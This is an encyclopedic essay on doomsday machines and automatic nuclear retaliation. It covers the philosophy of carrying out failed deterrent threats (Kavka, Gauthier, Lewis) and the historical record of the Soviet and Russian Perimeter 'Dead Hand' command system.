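Stanley Kubrick took the machine's name from Kahn for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). Smith notes that Kubrick based the film on *Red Alert* (1958), a thriller by Peter George. Kahn had discussed the novel in his essay as an ominous picture of accidental war, because a general in it cleverly gets around the safeguards and launches an attack on his own.

In the film, an American general orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union without the president's permission. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has built a doomsday machine out of hydrogen bombs jacketed with "cobalt thorium G", a fictional material whose fallout would cover the Earth for 93 years. It will go off automatically if a bomb lands or if anyone tries to disarm it. The Soviet premier had planned to announce the machine the following Monday. The American and Soviet leaders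 cooperate by telephone to stop the bombers, but one damaged B-52 gets through and drops its bomb.

Kubrick's machine is already running while still secret, so it has all the dangers of an automatic commitment and cannot yet deter anyone. Announcing it earlier might have prevented the disaster, because Washington would have had a strong reason to make sure that no general could order an attack alone, and the general could not have hoped for victory. But by the end both governments know that the attack is a mistake and want to stop the machine, and they could not have done so even if it had been announced.

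### Scale and automation

Kahn objected that the machine would kill too many people and that it would do so too automatically. He also rejected a version without the computer, but he did not examine an automatic arrangement that does limited harm.

| Objection | Leaders control a device that kills everyone | An automatic device does limited harm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure kills too many people | Applies | Does not apply |
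| Allies and neutral countries die in someone else's quarrel | Applies | Mostly does not apply |
| A few people hold power over the whole world | Applies | Does not apply |
| Nobody can stop a mistaken release | Does not apply before they give the order | Applies |
| The trigger covers the wrong cases | Leaders can correct for it | Applies |
| Two commitments may collide | Either side can hold back | Applies |

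Killing everyone adds little to deterrence if retaliation is certain. In the game of attack and retaliation, an attacker sure of punishment would refrain whether its payoff was −100 or −1. The size of the punishment matters when retaliation is doubtful. If the attacker's loss rose from 100 to 1,000, the probability of retaliation needed to deter it would fall from about 9 percent to about 1 percent. The Doomsday Machine combines certainty with the largest possible punishment, and in this simple model either one alone would deter an attack. The size of the punishment could still help deter an attacker who doubted that the machine worked, but that hardly justifies risking three billion lives.

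An automatic system that destroyed only one city, or merely cut off trade, would make a mistake less terrible, but it would be just as likely to punish the wrong party or miss the right one. Kahn's machine would go off after five nuclear explosions, whoever caused them. In his essay he imagined an American submarine accidentally firing missiles at the United States. He was discussing how the Soviets might react, but the same accident could set off a Doomsday Machine if five warheads exploded. A third country with five bombs could also set it off. An enemy who knew the threshold could explode four bombs without triggering the machine, so the owner would still need ordinary forces to deter that attack. Changing the threshold would only replace some of these errors with others.

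A limited automatic strike might still lead to a much larger war. If the system destroyed a single city, the leaders of the country attacked would be free to respond with everything they had. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling wanted forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory", and a small automatic strike could trigger that kind of reaction.

Kahn gave several reasons for calling the machine inexorable, and only one of them, that it removes the human element, conflicts with control, another of his six properties. He first praised the machine for removing the human element and then rejected it for the same reason. A retaliatory system can be simple and almost impossible to destroy and still wait for a human order or have a switch that stops it. Such a system would suit a government that fears losing the ability to retaliate. It would do much less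 for a government whose enemy doubts its willingness to retaliate, because the enemy would expect the government to use the switch.

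## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

A threat has failed once the attack it was meant to prevent has happened. In the nuclear game, the defender can then yield for a payoff of −20 or retaliate for a payoff of −100, and it knew this when it made the threat. Intending to retaliate seems rational because the intention may prevent the attack, but actually retaliating seems irrational because by then it can prevent nothing. Yet it is hard to see how rational people could intend to do something they already know will be irrational when the time comes.

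Philosophers argued in the 1970s and 1980s about whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed to deter. Their answers affect whether a government needs an automatic system. If a rational government can resolve to retaliate, and its enemies know that it is serious, a machine does not strengthen its commitment.

### Kavka's paradoxes

The philosopher Gregory Kavka set out a moral version of the puzzle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He imagined a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to answer it. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world. It would also kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka called this a Special Deterrent Situation. A defender is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

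1. Preventing an extremely harmful and unjust offence probably requires a real intention to harm innocent people in return, because a bluff would probably fail.
2. The intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence, or less.
4. If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

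Kavka added one moral assumption, that people should do whatever has the best expected consequences when the stakes are very high. To make this acceptable to people who reject utilitarianism, he limited it to cases where the wrong choice would probably bring disaster and serious injustice, and the right one carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

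It follows that the defender should form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had used that belief to condemn nuclear deterrence. Kavka argues that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention affects other people even if nobody acts on it.

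Kavka then argued that a rational and morally good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate. Such a defender would have to either disregard conclusive moral reasons against retaliating, which is immoral, or accept them and still be disposed to retaliate, which is irrational. A vengeful person can form the intention, so the good defender should try to become a worse person, which Kavka called self-corruption. This might take a programme of re-education that made revenge matter more to them than innocent lives. By the same reasoning, a defender who is already vengeful would be wrong to reform.

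The argument is hard to fault when all four conditions hold, but that may be rare. Kavka himself expected bluffing to be promising in most cases. He thought nuclear deterrence might be an exception, because strategists often claimed that it required a real intention to retaliate, and because a government that makes decisions collectively may find it hard to hide a bluff.

### A million dollars for an intention

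Kavka later constructed an example with no enemy and no moral stakes. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), an eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner finds at midnight that they intend to drink it the next afternoon, they will receive a million dollars in the morning. They can then change their mind and keep the money.

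Someone who plans to change their mind in the morning does not intend at midnight to drink the toxin. By the afternoon they will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make them ill. Since they know this in advance, they cannot sincerely intend to drink. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill them if they don't drink, signing away their fortune in that event, or paying a hypnotist to implant the intention. Kavka concluded that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

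A government that wants to deter an attack is in a similar position, with safety as the reward instead of a million dollars. But Kavka allowed that people who take pride in always keeping promises to themselves could give themselves a reason to drink the toxin by promising to do so. A government with that sort of pride might also mean its threats, though pride that outweighs a day's illness may not outweigh the loss of its remaining cities. Governments can also use the kinds of tricks that the contract forbids, many of which resemble Schelling's methods.

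### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that retaliating can be rational even when it does no good. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs his argument as follows. A rational agent chooses policies as well as single acts. A policy of retaliation best serves the defender's aims because it will probably deter the attack, but it can deter only if the defender would carry it out. It is therefore rational to adopt the policy, and since nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, retaliating must also be rational, provided that the circumstances are the ones the defender foresaw.

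If one attacker in ten would defy the threat, the policy of threatening retaliation is worth −10 on average in the nuclear game, compared with −20 for yielding. On Gauthier's view, a defender that faces a defiant attacker should retaliate and accept the payoff of −100, because its original calculation was sound and already included this possibility.

Gauthier's best argument is that the usual view of rationality is self-defeating, because it leaves rational people worse off than people who stick to their policies. Rational people then have to get around their own reasoning to get what they want. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he wrote that a rational person would drink the toxin. He imagined someone tied to a couch all night, with a tube in their mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention, the million dollars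 would be worth both the bad night and the illness. Gauthier argued that simply deciding to drink must then be rational too, since it earns the same money without the bad night.

But the person on the couch has no decision left to make at eight o'clock, while someone who has only made up their mind can still choose not to drink the vial, and has a good reason not to. The example shows that the apparatus is worth having and that it would be useful to be able to bind oneself by willpower alone, but not that a person who is free to refuse has a reason to drink. MacIntosh complains that Gauthier seems to infer that something is true because it would be advantageous if it were.

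MacIntosh also discusses Mark Vorobej's objection that retaliation is the best policy before the attack but restraint is the best policy afterwards, so an agent who acts on the best policy should switch. Gauthier could answer that a policy the defender can drop will not deter anyone, which gives the defender a reason to want one it cannot drop. But MacIntosh compares a resolve that cannot be dropped to a doomsday machine inside a person's head, and a defender with such a resolve does not freely choose to retaliate after the attack. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour likewise thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed that the defender would carry out the threat.

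By 1994 Gauthier had partly changed his mind. He now held that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if they had never made it. A farmer who promises to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own passes this test, because both farmers do better than they would by harvesting alone. A defender whose threat has failed normally fails the test, because retaliating would leave it at −100, whereas it would have ended at −20 if it had never made the threat. Gauthier acknowledged that this undercut his earlier defence of deterrence.

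Gauthier made an exception for policies that cover many threats. A defender whose policy had already prevented five attacks like the one in the game could retaliate against a sixth and end at −100, which is better than the −120 it would have lost by yielding to all six. But he ruled out "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring utter disaster on the threatener if they failed, because the loss would outweigh everything the policy had gained. That seems to exclude all-out nuclear retaliation.

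Gauthier's revised test also makes some promises hard to give. In one of his examples, a farmer who returns his neighbour's help has an 80 percent chance of ending with 8 and a 20 percent chance of ending with 0. If neither helps the other, he ends with 5. Exchanging help would give him 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise. But he would keep his word only if he turned out to be lucky. The neighbour would average 8 by helping on those terms and can get 9 by not helping, so the neighbour refuses. Gauthier's remedy was again a general policy, under which it can be rational to keep an occasional promise at a loss.

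### Lewis's separate verdicts

The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). Gauthier had called it inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied, "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He argued that the first can be right and the second wrong, even if the first causes the second.

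Lewis also considered an argument in Gauthier's favour. To implant an intention, people have to implant a desire strong enough to make them carry it out, and acting on a desire seems rational. Lewis replied that if the new desire conflicts with the rest of what they want, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense.

Lewis shows that one can approve the intention and condemn the act without contradiction. This doesn't explain how a rational defender could acquire the intention, and it gives an enemy no reason to believe that the defender has it. Someone who accepts Lewis's verdicts still has to resolve Kavka's second paradox, in which good and rational people cannot form the intention they need.

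Lewis thought the puzzle had little to do with American policy. After a large attack, a president would know that many weapons had exploded but not how much of the country was left or what the enemy could still fire. Surrender might be best, or a strike on the enemy's remaining weapons might save something. The president could never be sure that striking back would achieve nothing but vengeance. Lewis argued that an intention to strike back only when it was right to do so would be enough to deter any enemy, and that acting on it would not be wrong.

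This is a serious objection to the nuclear game, which assumes that the defender knows retaliation will make things worse. It also counts against automatic retaliation, since a machine might fire when a president would have surrendered. But Lewis relied on a surviving leader who could weigh the options, and on his judgment that the Soviet government was easy to deter.

### What a machine changes

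Kavka pointed out that self-corruption also hands the decision to an agent, in this case the defender's own more vengeful future self. If retaliation is left to a machine, no one has to become vengeful or hold an intention that will later seem pointless. Lewis listed automatic retaliation among the methods of deterrence that avoid the paradox.

MacIntosh distinguishes intending to do something from arranging for it to happen. The rationality of intending an act depends on the value of the act, while the rationality of arranging for an event depends on the expected value of the arrangement, including the harm it will probably prevent. If the billionaire in Kavka's toxin puzzle offered the million dollars for drinking the toxin immediately, rather than for intending to drink it later, anyone who thought the money worth a day's illness could intend to drink it and do so. Activating a retaliation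 machine is similar, because the reasons for pressing the button apply at the moment of choice.

Switching on the machine has the same expected value as Gauthier's policy of retaliation, and the defender can choose it without planning to do anything irrational. This solves the problem of intention, but if deterrence fails, retaliation is just as destructive and useless, and the defender still ends at −100.

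### Who is responsible for what the machine does

Kavka distinguished deliberately taking a risk of killing someone from taking a risk that one will later kill deliberately. A driver who rushes a patient to hospital at an unsafe speed takes the first risk, and a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang takes the second. The owner of a retaliation machine fits neither description well. Nobody will decide to kill when the machine fires, but the deaths will not be accidental, because the owner built the machine to kill in exactly those circumstances.

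MacIntosh argues that the retaliation can count as part of the act of installing the machine, since the owners wanted a mechanism that would retaliate after an attack. On this account they are responsible for what it does, because they began the action before the attack. The machine makes the responsible choice come earlier and may change who makes it. An officer who would have fired the missiles no longer has to decide, but the leaders who ordered the machine remain responsible when it carries out their instructions.

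When a leader makes the choice can affect how we judge it. A leader who retaliates by hand after a devastating attack may kill millions for nothing, while one who installs a machine beforehand accepts a risk of those deaths to prevent a similar disaster. If Kavka's conditions hold, installing the machine could be right even though firing the weapons by hand would be wrong. That defence depends on what the leaders knew about the risk, including the risk of a false trigger, and on whether a less dangerous method would have worked.

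In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Claire Finkelstein gives an example in which an earlier threat justifies a later harm. A parent may take something away from a child to carry out a legitimate threat, but could not have done so without warning the child first. The comparison with nuclear retaliation is weak, because most of the people retaliation would kill never had a chance to heed the warning. Lewis similarly regarded Soviet citizens as victims of their government.

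Responsibility also continues after installation if someone can switch the machine off. A government that inherits the machine and leaves it running is responsible for that choice. If the switch still works after an attack, whoever controls it faces the original puzzle of whether it is rational to retaliate, except that they would now retaliate by doing nothing.

### What the attacker has to believe

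A machine can make up for doubtful resolve only if the attacker believes that it exists and that nobody can switch it off. Suppose an attacker sees a 20 percent chance that the machine exists and, if it does, a 40 percent chance that its owners cannot stop it. If the attacker also expects the owners to stop the machine whenever they can, it puts the chance of retaliation at 8 percent. This is just below the 9 percent needed to deter the attacker, so it attacks, even if the machine is real and unstoppable.

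A convincing fake machine would deter as well as a real one, and would kill nobody if deterrence failed. Kavka's argument for a real intention assumes that the enemy would probably see through a bluff, and the same argument for a real machine rests on that assumption too. The defender therefore has to let the enemy learn enough to tell a real machine from a fake one.

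## How Perimeter passes a launch order after the leaders are dead

Philosophers asked whether a defender who could still retaliate would have any reason to do so. Soviet planners expected part of their missile force to survive an American attack, but they worried that the people who would order it to fire might be dead, or that the order might not reach the silos.

In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Pavel Podvig (2026), a researcher who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, uses "Dead Hand" for the whole Soviet procedure for retaliating even if an attack has killed the leaders. Newspapers tend to use the name for Perimeter itself, which is one of many communication systems that can deliver the launch order under that procedure. Perimeter does this by launching command missiles, which broadcast the order to other missiles by radio.

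Few official documents on either are public. Most of what outsiders know comes from a handful of insiders, including Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who worked on the system, and Gennady Khromov, who worked from the 1960s with the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry.

### The decision to wait

In the 1960s Soviet planners gave little thought to how they would command their missiles during a nuclear war. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig 2025), they assumed that a crisis would give them time to ready the force, send orders and, if necessary, delegate launch authority. They also assumed that many launchers would survive an attack or fire before it arrived.

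In the late 1960s, rival Soviet design bureaus proposed missiles suited to different strategies, in a dispute known as the "small civil war". Podvig (2008) explains in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the Soviet Union could keep its existing vulnerable missiles, which were useful mainly for striking first, or build missiles that could survive an attack. In the early 1970s the leadership chose to put multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos, planning to absorb an attack and then retaliate.

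The planners also considered launch on warning and rejected it as the main option. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and Soviet planners were confident that a significant share of their own missiles would survive and could be launched if orders reached them. Geography was another problem, because the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no radars stationed far forward, and its own would detect missiles too late to give the leaders much time. Satellites could confirm an attack but would add little time.

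American intelligence estimated in 1978 that about 650 of the 1,400 Soviet silo missiles could survive an American first strike. According to the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. The surviving missiles in either group could do terrible damage if they received a launch order.

This strategy made the command system a tempting target, because an attacker who could not destroy 1,400 silos might hope to destroy the few places that could order a launch. Work on Perimeter began in 1974. Fear of a decapitating strike grew in the 1980s, as the United States developed accurate submarine-launched missiles that could arrive with little warning. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarizes a 2009 *Wired* article, adds that the Soviet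 government believed President Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war. These fears came too late to explain why the project began, but they would have made it seem more urgent.

### From the alarm to the preliminary command

In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment could not carry out even a genuine launch order. The leaders first had to send a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order over several channels. Podvig thinks that in a crisis the General Staff, the central command body of the armed forces, could probably raise the forces' readiness before the preliminary command was sent, but that the command needed the leaders' authorization.

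*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a book that Podvig edited, concludes that this design rules out accidental and unauthorized launch orders. Khromov told Podvig that the designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but this goal is not evidence that they achieved it.

If the early-warning system detected missiles, it would raise an alarm that showed whether it had found a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers at the early-warning or air-defence command centres may have had to confirm the alarm before passing it on. Podvig thinks the most serious alarms may have gone straight to the General Staff before officers evaluated them.

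The General Staff's duty officer would then call the leaders over Kavkaz, a secure conference network. The call probably had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals called Cheget, the Soviet version of the "nuclear briefcase". Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that three officials have these terminals and that permission requires a code from at least two of them. Podvig has no reliable information about who had to join the call, but he considers it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. He told a reader of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that, as he understood it, the General Secretary could not skip the procedure.

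Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, gave the military a larger role in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials who confirmed key details. He wrote that the General Staff activated Perimeter and that the military held every code needed for an all-out attack. If he was right, the rules required officers to have the leaders' consent, but they were technically able to act without it.

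Yarynich described a case in which the command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operates the land-based missiles, issued a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, but officers in the other divisions recognized the error and did not.

The preliminary command authorized at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order later, under stated conditions. It did not itself order a launch, so leaders could send it in response to a doubtful alarm without starting a war. Podvig therefore thinks they would not have needed overwhelming evidence to send it. The leaders no longer had to choose, minutes before impact, between firing on sensor evidence and perhaps losing the chance to fire at all.

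But this arrangement depends on the leaders surviving long enough to send the command. If the first warhead killed them before they finished the conference call, the reserve post would have no authority and the launch equipment would stay locked. Sending the command at the start of a crisis would avoid this problem but would leave the system unlocked for days or weeks.

### Waiting for explosions

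After sending the preliminary command, the leaders and the General Staff would wait for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In handwritten notes on a copy of Podvig's book, Khromov wrote that the order to retaliate could be issued only after the first explosions. A false alarm would produce no explosions, so the procedure would stop.

Soviet leaders could still choose whether to retaliate. Podvig writes that they might have held back if one missile had landed, or even if one warhead had exploded, and treated it as an accident.

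In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate after the first warheads of an attack exploded but before the rest arrived. This required missiles that could take off while neighbouring silos were being hit. Engineers hardened the R-36M2, a heavy missile that NATO called the SS-18 Mod 5, from its electronics to its body, and its black coating apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov said the programme, especially the electronics, cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s. The need to retaliate quickly made a backup for the leaders more valuable, because an attacker might well destroy Moscow first.

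If the leaders were alive and in contact, they would give the launch order themselves. Otherwise a reserve command post could give it after confirming the explosions and establishing that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, which draws on Podvig's book, adds that the post would use its own authorization codes.

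Russia may have changed parts of this procedure. Its published 2020 nuclear doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, which would allow launch on warning. Podvig suspects that the statement may be meant partly to keep potential attackers uncertain. Russian radars are still too poorly placed to give the leaders much time, and he sees no sign that the basic procedure has changed.

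### The rocket that carries the order

An attacker can cut cables and bomb antennas if it knows where they are, but a rocket in flight is much harder to stop. From high above the country, the rocket's transmitter can reach missile fields thousands of kilometres apart. The United States had a similar rocket system.

Soviet engineers built the first command missile from the MR UR-100UTTH, a silo-based missile that NATO called the SS-17. The command missile carried a 1,412-kilogram radio unit instead of the ordinary version's four half-megaton warheads. The unit was designed to keep transmitting through jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions. Six of the missile's seven test flights between 1979 and 1986 succeeded, and the other partly succeeded. The weight and test record come from secondary reference works, so they are less certain than archival figures.

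The best archival evidence is a table in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with strategic weapons. Podvig reproduced it in 2008. It lists ten missiles under Perimeter for every year from 1984 to 1990, with a note that only six of them were actually Perimeter missiles.

Sources disagree about when Perimeter entered service. The usual date is January 1985, and IEEE Spectrum also gives 1985, but Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website. These dates may refer to different stages, since the Kataev table lists the rockets as in place in 1984 and testing apparently continued until 1986. Ryabikhin also repeats a claim, which he calls unconfirmed, that artificial intelligence software runs the central part of Perimeter.

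According to Blair, a command missile flies for about 30 minutes, passing over all the missile fields and transmitting the launch order. Podvig writes that silo missiles that survived the attack then launch automatically, without their crews going through the launch procedure. Blair said mobile missiles on trucks do the same. In later versions, the command missiles also send the order to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

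Later command missiles used mobile launchers. *Денят на Страшния съд*, a Bulgarian news report, lists Gorn, built on the Pioneer missile (SS-20), and Sirena, built on the Topol (SS-25). A Russian deputy defence minister said in 2019 that a third, Sirena-M, was planned. The report predicted that it would enter service by 2025 on a version of the newer Yars missile. Data that Russia and the United States exchanged under arms treaties placed the Sirena rockets with a regiment near Yurya, in Kirov region. The report is second-hand, but Blair's 1993 description of command rockets in SS-17 silos and on SS-25 launchers agrees with part of it.

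### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair later reconstructed what had happened.

1. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it enabled the station to act on its own.
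2. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, an SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site.
3. The rocket flew until it was within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan, and relayed the order from space.
4. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

The test demonstrated that an order could travel from a radio station to a combat missile through a rocket. It is weaker evidence about what would cause the station to send that order in a war. Blair wrote that electronic devices would detect a break in communications and nearby explosions, and that a small team would only have to carry out some mechanical procedures. He did not say whether the test simulated a break in communications or nearby explosions.

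The command missile is usually described as built from the SS-17, but the one in Blair's account of the test was an SS-20, which suggests that the test used the mobile Gorn version. The launches were also 40 minutes apart, although he says a command rocket flies for 30 minutes. The SS-18 may have fired some time after it received the order, but Blair does not explain the difference.

Blair expected that in wartime the General Staff's message would go from its underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker at Chekhov, 40 miles to the south. A buried low-frequency antenna there would send it on to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.

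### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

The best-known reserve command post lies under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. It is officially called Object 1335 and code-named Grot. The first proposals date from 1975–1980, according to a poster about the history of the military unit that runs it. The Russian investigative group Dossier Center found the poster, and Podvig published it in translation. Engineers wanted a command post with "absolute" protection, meaning it could withstand a direct nuclear strike, and they had to show that antennas deep underground could work. In 1981 they measured the mountain's rock and found it unusually transparent to radio waves. Construction began under a decision of 25 January 1982.

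The bunker was therefore probably unfinished when Perimeter went on duty, which fits Blair's account that the wartime radio station was near Moscow. The bunker is one of many reserve posts, some of them airborne. InternetUA's *Глибоко під Уралом ховають "Мертву руку"* (2026), relaying a Sunday Times report, says the bunker's task is to send long-wave signals to the mobile launchers that carry the command missiles.

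Novosti's *PLANINA SUDNJEG DANA* cites Viktor Khalin, a retired major-general who helped create Perimeter in the 1970s and led its modernization from 2005 to 2010. He said that President Putin signed a secret decree in May 2005 ordering a new control element, which reached the bunker by 2010. A much larger building programme followed. *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), by the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, reports, based on procurement records, that the Russian military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site between 2018 and 2024. Podvig disputes the word "reactivated" but accepts that a major upgrade took place.

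| Claim about Object 1335 | Where it comes from | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction began in 1982 | The unit's own history poster | Well supported, though a poster is not an archive file |
| About 20,000 tonnes of steel, 2018–2024 | Procurement documents | Good evidence of purchases |
| At least 24 chambers, with main and emergency exits 2.5 km apart | Documents, as The Insider reports them | Fairly good |
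| On combat duty since 2023 | A 2025 publication by a Russian colonel | One officer's statement |
| Under more than 300 metres of granite | Novosti, second-hand | Weak |
| 1.5 kilometres deep | A Romanian broadcaster, second-hand | Very weak |

The last figure comes from Antena 3's *„Obiectul 1335” sau, pur și simplu, „Mâna moartă a lui Putin”*. Antena 3 also dates Putin's decree to May 2025, which cannot be right if Khalin had finished modernizing the system by 2010. According to The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker*, Putin said on 11 November 2020 that a new hardened command post for the strategic forces was nearly complete. Purchases for Object 1335 were near their peak at the time, so he may have meant that bunker, but he may also have meant a different one.

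### Yarynich's account and Podvig's

Yarynich told Wired in 2009 that a high official would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. Until then it lay half-dormant. Once on, it worked through four if-then steps:

1. If it was on, it would check seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.
2. If one seemed to have done so, it would check whether any link to the General Staff's war room still worked.
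3. If a link did, and some time passed without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it would shut down, on the assumption that officials were still alive to order a counterattack.
4. If the link was dead, it would pass launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

Podvig's account is similar. The leaders must authorize retaliation in advance, nuclear explosions must occur, and contact with the leaders must be lost before a reserve post takes over. The agreement is only partial confirmation, because Podvig cites Yarynich's 2003 book for several of these steps. Khromov's notes give him partly independent support, especially for the requirement that explosions come first.

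The accounts differ most over when someone turns the system on. Yarynich says an official does this during a crisis, perhaps long before any missile is launched. Podvig says leaders would normally send the preliminary command only after the early-warning system had detected an attack, and that activation in advance was a 1980s proposal that failed to win enough support. If Podvig is right, a surprise attack that killed the leaders within minutes could defeat the system, whereas on Yarynich's account it could still work if tensions had risen beforehand.

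Yarynich and Podvig also define Perimeter differently. Yarynich used the name for the system that monitors sensors, tests conditions and hands over authority. Podvig assigns those jobs to the command posts and uses "Perimeter" for the rockets and radio links that carry the resulting order. He describes no equivalent of the timed shutdown in Yarynich's third step. In 2025 he used "Dead Hand" for an arrangement in which the reserve post launches automatically, but in 2026 he used it for the general approach, whether or not people carry out the final step.

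### Where people still decide

| Stage | Who decides | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Early-warning officers and the General Staff | They can judge the alarm false, although some alarms may pass upward automatically |
| Preliminary command | The political and military leaders | They can decline to send it, and no launch order can then go out |
| First explosions, leaders alive | The leaders | They can decide not to retaliate |
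| First explosions, contact lost | Officers at a reserve command post | Unknown |
| Order broadcast to the silos | Nobody | Surviving missiles fire without their crews |

The silo crews clearly no longer have any discretion. A crew has to carry out an ordinary launch order, and some of its members might refuse or ask for confirmation. The command missile removes that possibility, along with the delay and the risk that the crew is dead and cannot launch.

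How much freedom the officers at the reserve post have matters more and is the hardest thing to find out. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but says outsiders don't know how much autonomy the operators had. Officers told to send the order whenever the conditions held would have had much less room to refuse than officers told to use their judgment. Podvig doubts there is much difference between an operator who turns a key when a red light comes on and a wire that does it for him.

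With Perimeter, the attacker also has to estimate whether the officers at a reserve post would send the launch order. In the nuclear game, attacking was worthwhile whenever the chance of retaliation was below about 9 percent. Suppose the attacker sees a 70 percent chance that the leaders send the preliminary command in time, an 80 percent chance that a reserve post survives and gets the order through, and a 50 percent chance that the officers there send it. The chance of retaliation is then 28 percent, well above the threshold. If the attacker thinks it can strike so fast that the leaders have only a 10 percent chance of sending the command in time, the chance of retaliation drops to 4 percent and the attack looks worthwhile again. More bunkers and rockets cannot make up for this, because even if a post were certain to survive and get the order through, the chance of retaliation would rise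 only to 5 percent.

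## How automatic Perimeter was, and why it was kept secret

Former Soviet officers have given two accounts of what Perimeter would do if an attack destroyed Moscow. In one, officers at a reserve command post decide whether to send the launch order. In the other, equipment sends it automatically. The former officers were speaking from memory, and they disagree even about whether engineers ever finished the automatic part.

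### What the witnesses said

Much of the testimony comes from interviews that John Hines, a former American military analyst, and his colleagues conducted with retired Soviet officials in the early 1990s. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) reported the results to the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, and Hines (1995) included the interview records in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*. Other witnesses spoke to journalists or published their own accounts.

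| Witness | Position | When he spoke | Does a person still have to act once contact is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Retired colonel-general, former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | December 1992 | No, once the system is active |
| Andrian Danilevich | Retired colonel-general, 26 years in the General Staff | Early 1990s | Yes, because planners dropped the automatic trigger |
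| Bruce Blair | American expert who interviewed Russian designers and operators | 1993 | Barely: a small team carries out mechanical steps |
| Valery Yarynich | Retired colonel who worked on the system | 2003 and 2009 | Yes, duty officers in a bunker |
| Viktor Khalin | Retired major-general who helped create and later modernize the system | 2022 to 2026 | It depends on the mode |

Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines that Russia's Dead Hand system would automatically launch every remaining missile even if an attack destroyed all the command centres and killed all the leaders. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the launch of several command rockets, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button." When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin replied that it was not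 on and was meant to be active only in a crisis.

Danilevich contradicted him. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), which published the Pentagon study, Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers, considered them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said that the trigger was in place for use in crises. The sources cited for this passage are interviews with Korobushin, Danilevich, Vitalii Kataev of the Central Committee and Viktor Surikov, a defence analyst. Kataev and Surikov also helped Hines arrange interviews and weigh each witness's testimony, so they were not entirely independent of the others.

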